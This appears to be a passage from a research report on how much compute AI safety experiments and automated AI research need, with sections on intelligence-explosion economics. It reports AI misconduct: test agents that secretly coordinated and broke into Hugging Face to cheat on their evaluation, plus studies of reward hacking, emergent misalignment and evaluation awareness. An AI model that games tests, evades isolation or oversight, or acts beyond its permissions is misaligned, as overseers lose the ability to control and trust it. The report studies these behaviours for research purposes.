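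Small models do generalise further than that. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside the training subject, 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to the change were the same for all three training sets. When they replaced the output of the top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the model trained on financial advice. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads did not help.

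This suggests that different harmful data can cause misalignment through partly shared components. But all three experiments used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether a frontier model would use similar components.

Researchers who study only the small version can also draw the wrong conclusions about remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code usually became misaligned after they had learned the task, so stopping training early prevented misalignment in 71% of affected cases with little loss of skill. Models trained on medical advice became misaligned much sooner, and stopping early never prevented it without a substantial loss of skill. A researcher who studied only small models would probably use data like the medical advice, since insecure code has little effect on them, and might conclude that early stopping does not work. They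 could check this by fine-tuning a large open model.

Small models are therefore useful for finding possible causes and remedies, which researchers then need to check in a large model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking this way, using a simple puzzle that teaches models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to cheat. One of them later cheated in 14% of its apparently successful solutions to ordinary programming problems.

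### The Hugging Face incident

Some misbehaviour depends on many capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) working at once. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research six days of access to investigate, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

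OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test worked so that they could cheat on it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A large group is also more likely to include an agent that does something rare. If one agent in 5,000 would set up a way to communicate, a test with 10 agents would have a 0.2% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 20,000 would have a 98% chance.

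The agents' ability probably mattered too. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% to the released GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares would measure the difference between the models only if OpenAI had run equal numbers of agents on each.

Researchers could study all this without training another model. They could run groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents in a sealed environment, on several existing models, and compare the results. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake, so a smaller experiment could assign such tasks on purpose to make the behaviour more likely. The smaller experiment might still miss behaviour that only a very large group would show.

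### What these experiments cost

The table compares three experiments on existing models with a new frontier run. The first figure is an upper limit because it assumes the chips Chaudhary and colleagues used for about 30 hours ran at a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. The second assumes each of the 5,400 fine-tuning examples Schreiber and Goldstein used for each model has 500 tokens. The third assumes each agent processes 10 million tokens on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Running a model takes about a third of the operations needed to train it on the same text.

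| Experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Probing open models for evaluation awareness | up to 1.1 × 10^20 | 1/930,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on insecure code | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1/90,000,000 |
| Running 1,200 agents | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1/42,000 |
| Training a new frontier model | 10^26 | 1 |

Even if these assumptions are wrong by a factor of 100, the experiments take less than 1/400 of the compute of the frontier run. They are also quicker. A fine-tuning run by Schreiber and Goldstein took 43 training steps, while Chan and colleagues note that a frontier run can last three months or more. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes emergent misalignment experiments that each used only a single GPU to fine-tune models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

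These experiments may therefore need a model as capable as the best available, but a developer that already has one needs very little compute to run them.

### Questions that need more training

Finding out when a behaviour arises requires checkpoints from different stages of training. Heidari and colleagues could study this without any new training because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, had published checkpoints from four stages. The 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of evaluation awareness in 0.9% of its answers after pretraining, 3.4% after training on example answers, and 6.1% at the end. Their probes showed that the model could already distinguish tests from ordinary use after pretraining, and that the distinction became clearer after training on example answers and then changed little.

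If nobody saved checkpoints at the right moments, researchers have to repeat part of the training. Beigi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning and tested the model as it learned. Its solutions to the programming problems became more correct for about 100 steps, then mostly stopped working as the model increasingly cheated. Its answers to questions about the flawed test program predicted the cheating before it became common. A developer could look for the same warning in a frontier model by testing checkpoints during a run it was doing anyway.

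To find the cause of a behaviour, researchers have to change something and train again. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 30% of a 10^26 FLOP run, and a behaviour appears two-thirds of the way through it. A developer could return to a checkpoint from just before the behaviour appeared, change the reward and repeat the remaining third. This would take 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the whole run, for each change tested. Using a shorter run or a smaller model instead is risky, because public forecasts of reinforcement learning have extrapolated only by a factor of two or three, and the safest algorithm can change with size.

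The most expensive questions to answer are about pretraining, such as whether removing certain texts from the training data would make a frontier model less sycophantic. A team would probably compare smaller models rather than train a second frontier model, then check the result at one or two larger sizes and accept the risk that the trend reverses again.

### Who can do the experiments

People outside the leading companies often lack the access they need to the models, even when they could afford the compute. Chaudhary and colleagues could not probe closed frontier models, because a probe needs the model's internal activations and customers see only its answers. Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but they could not test early stopping because the service did not give them checkpoints from during the fine-tuning. They lowered the learning rate instead,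 which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

Open models give outsiders much more freedom. Anyone with enough chips can probe or fine-tune DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, though even running it takes many chips. Olmo's developers also published checkpoints from earlier in training, but few others do.

Investigators with special permission also face limits. Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand records of what the agents did, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and earlier incidents during training were outside the report's scope. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs cause such behaviour. Investigators would need deep access, including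 to records and checkpoints from the training runs, which only the developer has.

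## How would a minimum experiment size limit automated AI research?

If AI systems could do the work of a developer's researchers, the developer would have far more research labour but the same number of chips. The automated researchers could propose ideas, write code and interpret results, but they would still need compute to test the ideas. The speed of research would then depend on how well extra thought can replace experiments and on how small a useful experiment can be.

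### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that combines two inputs. Let *E* be the compute available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour (human or automated) and *R* the pace of software progress, each measured so that its present level is 1. Then

*R* = [γ*E*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. ρ controls how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *R* = *E*^γ · *L*^(1−γ), and extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, the pace of progress can never exceed γ^(1/ρ),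 however many researchers there are.

In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the two inputs equal weights and sets ρ to −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−5), so even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make progress only 32 times faster. The table applies the formula to other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

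| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A thousandfold increase in labour is a realistic case to consider. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks, which suggests a workforce of about 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they estimate 2 million to 200 million, while leading developers now employ thousands of people.

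Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute would matter little early in an intelligence explosion, when labour is 10 to 1,000 times its present level. The table supports this when labour is near 10 times its present level. At 1,000 times, the speed-up is three times as large if ρ is 0 as it is if ρ is −0.2.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's weight at present levels equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight of compute nearer two-thirds than a half. With ρ still at −0.2, a weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

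### Evidence from factories

The best-known argument that compute would block an explosion uses a value of σ from manufacturing. Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories, which gives a ceiling of about 6 with equal weights. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

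Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these figures. The ratio of labour to machinery in the factory data typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Studies that cover longer periods find higher values of σ, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. That takes companies years, but fast automated researchers might do it in days or weeks.

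Factory statistics also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

These are good reasons not to apply a number from washing-machine factories to AI laboratories, but they don't show what the right number is. The survey collected eight guesses, and Davidson's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible is a judgement about the point in dispute.

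### When a speed-up becomes an explosion

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a dramatic acceleration, so a limit on speed and an explosion need separate treatment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect the two with an equation for software quality *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*E*, *L*)^λ.

*F* is the combined research effort from the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. In this equation, ideas become harder to find as software improves if the exponent φ is below 1, and easier if it is above 1.

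Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so labour grows in proportion to *A*. Whether growth explodes depends on σ.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Labour can replace compute, so research effort grows as fast as *A* |
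| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Fixed compute holds back part of the growth in effort |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | Effort reaches a ceiling, so only easier ideas could keep growth accelerating |

If φ were above 1, a team of human researchers that never grew could set off an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model an explosion is unlikely if σ is below 1 and possible if it is above 1.

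Researchers often combine the two exponents into the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/(1 − φ). The condition then becomes *r* > 1 for σ above 1, and (1 − γ)*r* > 1 for σ equal to 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI. The central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three meet the condition for σ above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else held progress back, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

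But if σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the same estimates fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and growth fades. The estimates are also very uncertain, and one has a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, which probably makes *r* look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

Diminishing returns also mean that reaching a 32-fold ceiling would speed up software progress only briefly. The average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates puts φ very close to 0, so a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount to *A* each year. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency now triples every year. If progress jumped at once to 32 times its present speed and research effort then stayed fixed at the ceiling, software would become about 36 times as efficient in the first year, a little over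 three years' progress at today's rate. In the second year, efficiency would only double, which is slower than today.

### Measuring σ in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI research. They collected 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each firm-year they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of compute and the amount used. The longest series, DeepMind's, covers 11 years.

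Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do. If σ is high, a company will respond to a fall in the price of compute by using much more compute per employee. With *K*res for research compute, *H* for headcount, *w* for pay and *r*ₖ for the price of compute,

ln(*K*res/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*ₖ) + constant.

For example, if pay doubles relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

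Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they used raw compute as the input. The estimate is above 1 because companies increased their compute per employee by a larger factor than the price of compute fell relative to pay. On this estimate, labour can replace compute, and a software intelligence explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough.

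They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. In this version the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

*E* = *x* · *K*res/*K*tra,

where *K*tra is the compute used for training and *x* is the extrapolation factor. A company whose research compute equals its training compute can therefore run *x* such experiments.

The price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay, because the compute used in frontier runs has grown faster than its price has fallen. With near-frontier experiments as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so doubling the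 researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress. An explosion would then need φ to be above 1.

As long as *x* stays constant, its value doesn't affect either estimate, because it only changes the constant term in the regression. The conditions for an explosion also stay the same. A developer with *x* at 1,000 can run many more experiments than one with *x* at 10, but both eventually reach a ceiling if σ is below 1. More efficient software doesn't raise the ceiling in this version, because it improves experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The limit would relax only if *x* rose.

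Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Check | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local pay levels used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| A different way of calculating the price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

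They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating the price of compute differently gives an elasticity of 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 325. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of 1. The finding that labour replaces compute therefore depends on how the price of compute is calculated. The other version gave an elasticity near or below zero in every check, but it relies on a number that nobody had measured.

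### The missing record of experiment compute

That number is research compute. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no comparable figures for other years or companies, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" because this assumption treats the number of frontier experiments as constant.

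A later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that, as in Denain and Wu's figure, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. That ratio of 9 to 1 is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Josh You counted as an experiment any training that did not directly affect the parameters of a released model, while the figure Whitfill and Wu used may include some of those runs as training.

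If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would do no harm, because the constant term would absorb it too, but a ratio that changed over time would matter a great deal. Suppose a company's headcount grew tenfold while the price of a frontier run, measured in salaries, rose a thousandfold. The table gives the σ that follows from different histories of the number of experiments, in a simplified calculation that uses only the start and end of the period.

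| Number of near-frontier experiments | Experiments per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| Rose tenfold | Unchanged | 0 |
| Stayed constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume | Fell tenfold | 0.33 |
| Fell tenfold | Fell a hundredfold | 0.67 |
| Fell a hundredfold | Fell a thousandfold | 1 |

The true σ would be higher than the constant ratio suggests if companies had been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments over time, and lower if they had been able to run more. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the ratio varies between companies, at about 7 to 1 for Z.ai and 3 to 1 for MiniMax.

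The constant ratio also weakens one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments for the second version. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, yet it changed the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. But their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, so they added to one side of the equation a quantity that was already on the other side. If headcount had never changed, the added term would have fit the data perfectly and left σ at exactly zero, even if raw compute had been the right input. The large change is therefore poor evidence for either version.

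Davidson points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates consistent with this drop in experiments. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while the stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of only about 3.3.

The argument counts against the combination of an elasticity near zero and a constant *x*. It is weaker for a single company, which may have kept its number of experiments steady by acquiring a growing share of the world's chips.

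### Counting the experiments

You's estimate allows a rough count. Suppose a developer trains one frontier model a year and spends nine times as much compute on experiments. If it has 2 million automated researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, they would have to share the experiments as follows.

| Smallest useful experiment | Experiments a year | Automated researchers per experiment |
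|---|---|---|
| A full frontier run | 9 | 222,000 |
| One hundredth of a frontier run | 900 | 2,200 |
| One thousandth of a frontier run | 9,000 | 220 |

The developer could give every automated researcher one experiment a month only if each experiment used about 2.7 million times less compute than a frontier run. If the frontier run uses 10^26 FLOP, each experiment would get about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which by Barnett's count is as much as the whole original Transformer paper used. Experiments of that size can therefore be very useful, but the developer would have to use them to learn about models trained with millions of times more compute.

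Real research mixes experiments of different sizes, and the largest can use most of the compute even when they are rare. Suppose that finding one worthwhile improvement takes 1,000 tests at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale, ten at a hundredth, and one full-scale run to confirm the result. The 1,000 small tests together use a tenth of a frontier run's compute, as do the ten medium ones, and the confirmation uses a full run's, for a total of 1.2 runs per improvement. Nine runs' worth of compute a year would then be enough for 7.5 improvements.

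Automated researchers with perfect judgement might not need any small or medium tests, but the developer could still confirm only nine improvements a year. Without the full-scale confirmation, even the original wasteful procedure would yield 45 a year. A developer could test several improvements in one full-scale run, but if the run went badly, it would be hard to tell which one was responsible.

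Full-scale runs also take time. Suppose that 5% of the time needed for a given amount of progress goes on full-scale runs that nobody can shorten, shrink or skip. If automation makes everything else *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/*s*).

If 5% of research time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, making the rest ten times faster makes research 6.9 times faster overall, and making the rest 100 times faster makes research 16.8 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, research could be at most 20 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a special case of the constant elasticity of substitution production function, with ρ at −1 and a weight of 0.05 on the fixed input. The limit would be 100 times if the fixed share were 1%, and 5 times if it were 20%.

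The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. Even when a run was already planned, researchers may have to wait three months or more for it to end before taking the next step. Developers may avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs needed to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

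### How researchers judge the evidence

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed". They leave open whether experiments must grow with frontier runs, but consider a software intelligence explosion possible overall. Whitfill and Wu say their results are limited by unreliable data, the small number of companies and the assumption that all research labour is of equal quality. They do not claim to know which of their two versions is right. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the earlier findings as inconclusive.

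Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function by asking how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three parts:

- Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
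- An increase in efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
- Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required about a twelvefold gain, and the fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported. On this evidence, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they expect the gain per point to grow as models improve.

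A shortage of experiments would have the opposite effect. If automated researchers spent more of their time waiting for compute, each further gain in ability would speed up research less. The 15% threshold could then become harder to reach just as AI systems became good enough to meet it. The calibration can't show whether this will happen, because it uses data from a period when compute was growing quickly.

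Labour can also face limits that have little to do with the size of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, where each experiment is cheap. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns fell much faster than those from human labour and levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Smaller experiments alone would not have solved this problem.

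*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, an explosion occurred in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this figure as a probability.

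He sets the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, yet his model allows an explosion because the share of tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking, which keeps raising the ceiling. The compute in his model runs the automated researchers, and he deliberately leaves out compute for experiments. His 49% therefore applies to a world where experiments are not a bottleneck. By the same logic, a limit from full-scale runs would matter less if the share of progress that depended on them kept shrinking.

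Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 or more in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. Forethought published that estimate in a rough research note in 2025, before Whitfill and Wu's paper, and Davidson called it very tentative.

AI companies hold most of the figures that would narrow these estimates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no public record of how research spending on compute has changed over time, and the mix of experiments behind the 90% figure is unclear. There are also almost no data on how much compute developers use to run AI systems for research. This growing use competes with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had risen a hundredfold in six months.

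## Can the minimum size be lowered as AI research improves?

If a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. That number would rise if researchers could get answers from smaller runs, which means raising the extrapolation factor *x*. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as a constant, which would be right if AI systems were no better than people at learning from small runs. But better researchers might well learn more from them. A single increase in *x*, say from 1,000 to 10,000, would only raise the limit on the pace of progress. To remove the limit, *x* has to keep rising as software improves, and only some ways of shrinking experiments can make it do so.

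### Old questions become cheap

Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so experiments that need only such a model also take less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If frontier runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year over the same period, they became 16,000 to 78,000 times larger. The fraction of a frontier run needed to match GPT-2 would then have fallen by a factor of 11 million to 55 million.

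In his research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson uses this effect to argue against a compute bottleneck. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a fixed ability. A software explosion would therefore increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of AI labour. Davidson anticipates the objection that progress may depend on near-frontier experiments, such as those using 1% of a company's compute. More efficient software does not increase the number of these experiments.

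Whether this objection succeeds depends on the question an experiment has to answer. Some questions can be answered only with a sufficiently capable model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He suggests that both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2 but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. As software improves, a much smaller run can produce a model good enough for such research. For example, Khatri and colleagues could study reinforcement learning on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

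Other questions are about the amount of compute itself, such as whether a method still works in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Better software does not reduce the compute needed to answer these. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If a developer keeps enlarging its largest run, it will keep meeting new questions of this kind. If it stops, questions about ability will take steadily less compute to answer, while those about the largest run will take as much as before.

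### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can also raise *x* by extrapolating more carefully, which uses labour to save compute. A forecast's error is roughly the error in the estimated slope of the scaling law multiplied by the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. Going from *x* = 1,000 to *x* = 1,000,000 doubles that logarithm, so researchers must halve the error in the slope to keep the forecast as accurate. If the error comes only from random variation between runs, that takes four times as many runs. But each run uses a thousandth of the compute, so the whole set uses 1/250 as much compute.

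Random noise is therefore a weak reason to expect a minimum size. Automated researchers could also tune small runs more thoroughly than people have time to, but they would still miss a bend in the curve that begins only at a larger size.

Davidson also suggests stopping unpromising experiments early. A team looking for the best of 16 methods could run all of them for an eighth of the full length, continue the best four to the halfway point, and finish only the best one. This would take the compute of 4 full runs instead of 16. But the team might discard a method that starts slowly and wins later, as the longer answer limit did in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Early stopping is safer for rejecting runs that have clearly failed than for choosing between methods that improve at different rates.

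A developer can also attach tests to a training run that it needs for a product anyway. It could save a checkpoint and continue training from there with one change for another 1% of the run's length. Ten such tests would use a tenth of the compute of the full run and show how each change behaves at full size. They would not show what happens if the change is present from the start, and they would miss faults that take weeks to develop.

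Neither method can keep raising *x* for long. Early stopping saves a limited factor on each comparison, and the number of production runs depends on the stock of chips and the size of the runs. Once the developer had made full use of even a large saving, the condition for an explosion would be the same as before.

### Predicting results without running the experiment

The largest saving would come from predicting which ideas will work before testing them. Suppose 1 in 50 new ideas works, and a researcher recognises 80% of the good ones but wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones. If the developer tests only approved ideas, about 1 in 13 will work, so it needs about a quarter as many experiments per success as it would if it tested every idea. If the researcher wrongly approves only 2% of the bad ideas, almost half of the tests will succeed. The saving here can't exceed a factor of 50, because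 the developer still has to test each good idea once to confirm it. The limit could rise over time if good ideas become rarer.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its own models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That is a modest advantage, and making a better decision than a human researcher is easier than predicting an experiment well enough to skip it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, for example, found that language models still forecast reinforcement learning curves poorly.

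Results on other research skills are uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reviewers rated AI systems' research ideas highly in one study, but in another the systems were weak in both taste (the ability to choose promising ideas) and execution. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. It would also be easiest to train a model to predict results on problems that are easy to score.

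A predictor trained mainly on small experiments may learn to reject methods whose advantage appears only at scale, because its training records could include hundreds of methods that failed in small runs and were never tried in large ones. A developer would need some large experiments to correct this bias, possibly including tests of methods the predictor had rejected.

Davidson mentions an extreme case where an unlimited number of AI systems do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could replace compute completely. He says this is infeasible in practice. But AI systems also run on chips, and one that worked through a neural network's arithmetic in words would use far more operations than the network. Predicting a result saves compute only if the prediction takes less computation than the experiment.

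### Progress during a shortage of frontier experiments

Davidson argues from history that algorithmic progress kept its pace while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. If the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training runs and chips had held for a decade, the number of such experiments the world could run would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64.

But steady progress during such a fall does not show that *x* rose. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, so extra labour may have made up for the missing experiments. Larger runs may also have helped by making existing methods more valuable. In a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips, labour would still grow, but the help from larger runs would disappear.

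Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips. At the chip's peak rate of roughly 10^15 operations per second, 100 H100s could perform at most about 6 × 10^22 operations in a week. That is a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, but only about 1/1,700 of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Josephson could be right about the absolute size of these experiments while *x* stayed constant or rose. If a useful experiment always took a thousandth of a frontier run, it would have grown from 3 × 10^20 FLOP at the time of GPT-3 to 10^23 FLOP in 2025. If it had stayed at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, *x* would have risen from 1,000 to more than 300,000. The large "small" experiments that Josephson describes fit a constant *x* better. However, companies may run experiments that large because they can afford to, not because smaller ones would fail.

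Barnett's count of the compute behind published methods falls between these two histories. The compute behind his typical method shrank relative to frontier runs. If the smallest useful experiment had shrunk at the same rate, *x* would have grown by a factor of 1.6 a year.

Josephson concludes that the speed of AI progress will depend on how easily AI systems can find methods whose benefits grow with scale. He expects taste and theoretical understanding to guide the search, so automated researchers could raise *x* if they had better taste than people.

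### Research aimed at a fixed amount of compute

A developer could also stop trying to predict the results of ever larger runs and look for methods that make the best use of the compute it has. It could then test those methods at the size it planned to use. But many past gains may have depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared Transformers with LSTMs.

Cunningham and colleagues take up this problem in an appendix. Economists usually model AI capability as

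*C* = *A* · *T*,

where *C* is an index of capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In this model, doubling *A* always doubles *C*. Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach and colleagues' results conclusive evidence that the model is wrong, which is a strong claim about curves fitted to very small runs. To show how different the outcome could be, they describe an extreme alternative:

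*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*.

Here min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, improving algorithm quality from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvements add nothing until the developer has more compute. If *T* then rises to 200, algorithms of quality 200 give a capability of 40,000. A developer with a fixed *T* of 100 could therefore automate all its researchers, discover much better algorithms, and still have a capability of only 10,000.

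But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. Companies that expected larger runs had a reason to develop methods for them, but little reason to develop methods for runs far beyond their reach, which they could not have tested anyway. If compute stopped growing, or an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, research might turn towards making better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift directed technical change.

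Past progress at small scale gives a rough baseline for such research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimates that pretraining became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. The small-scale rate may understate what a deliberate effort could achieve, since the largest companies were aiming at larger runs. It may also overstate it, because researchers had a growing supply of compute to search for improvements.

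Two examples suggest what researchers can do with limited compute. Muon came out of contests to train a small model quickly and later worked, with fixes, at a trillion parameters. Josephson's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had limited access to advanced chips. Its final run took 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. However, Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek was trying to improve the efficiency of a run that was still very large. Neither example shows progress continuing for years at a fixed amount of compute.

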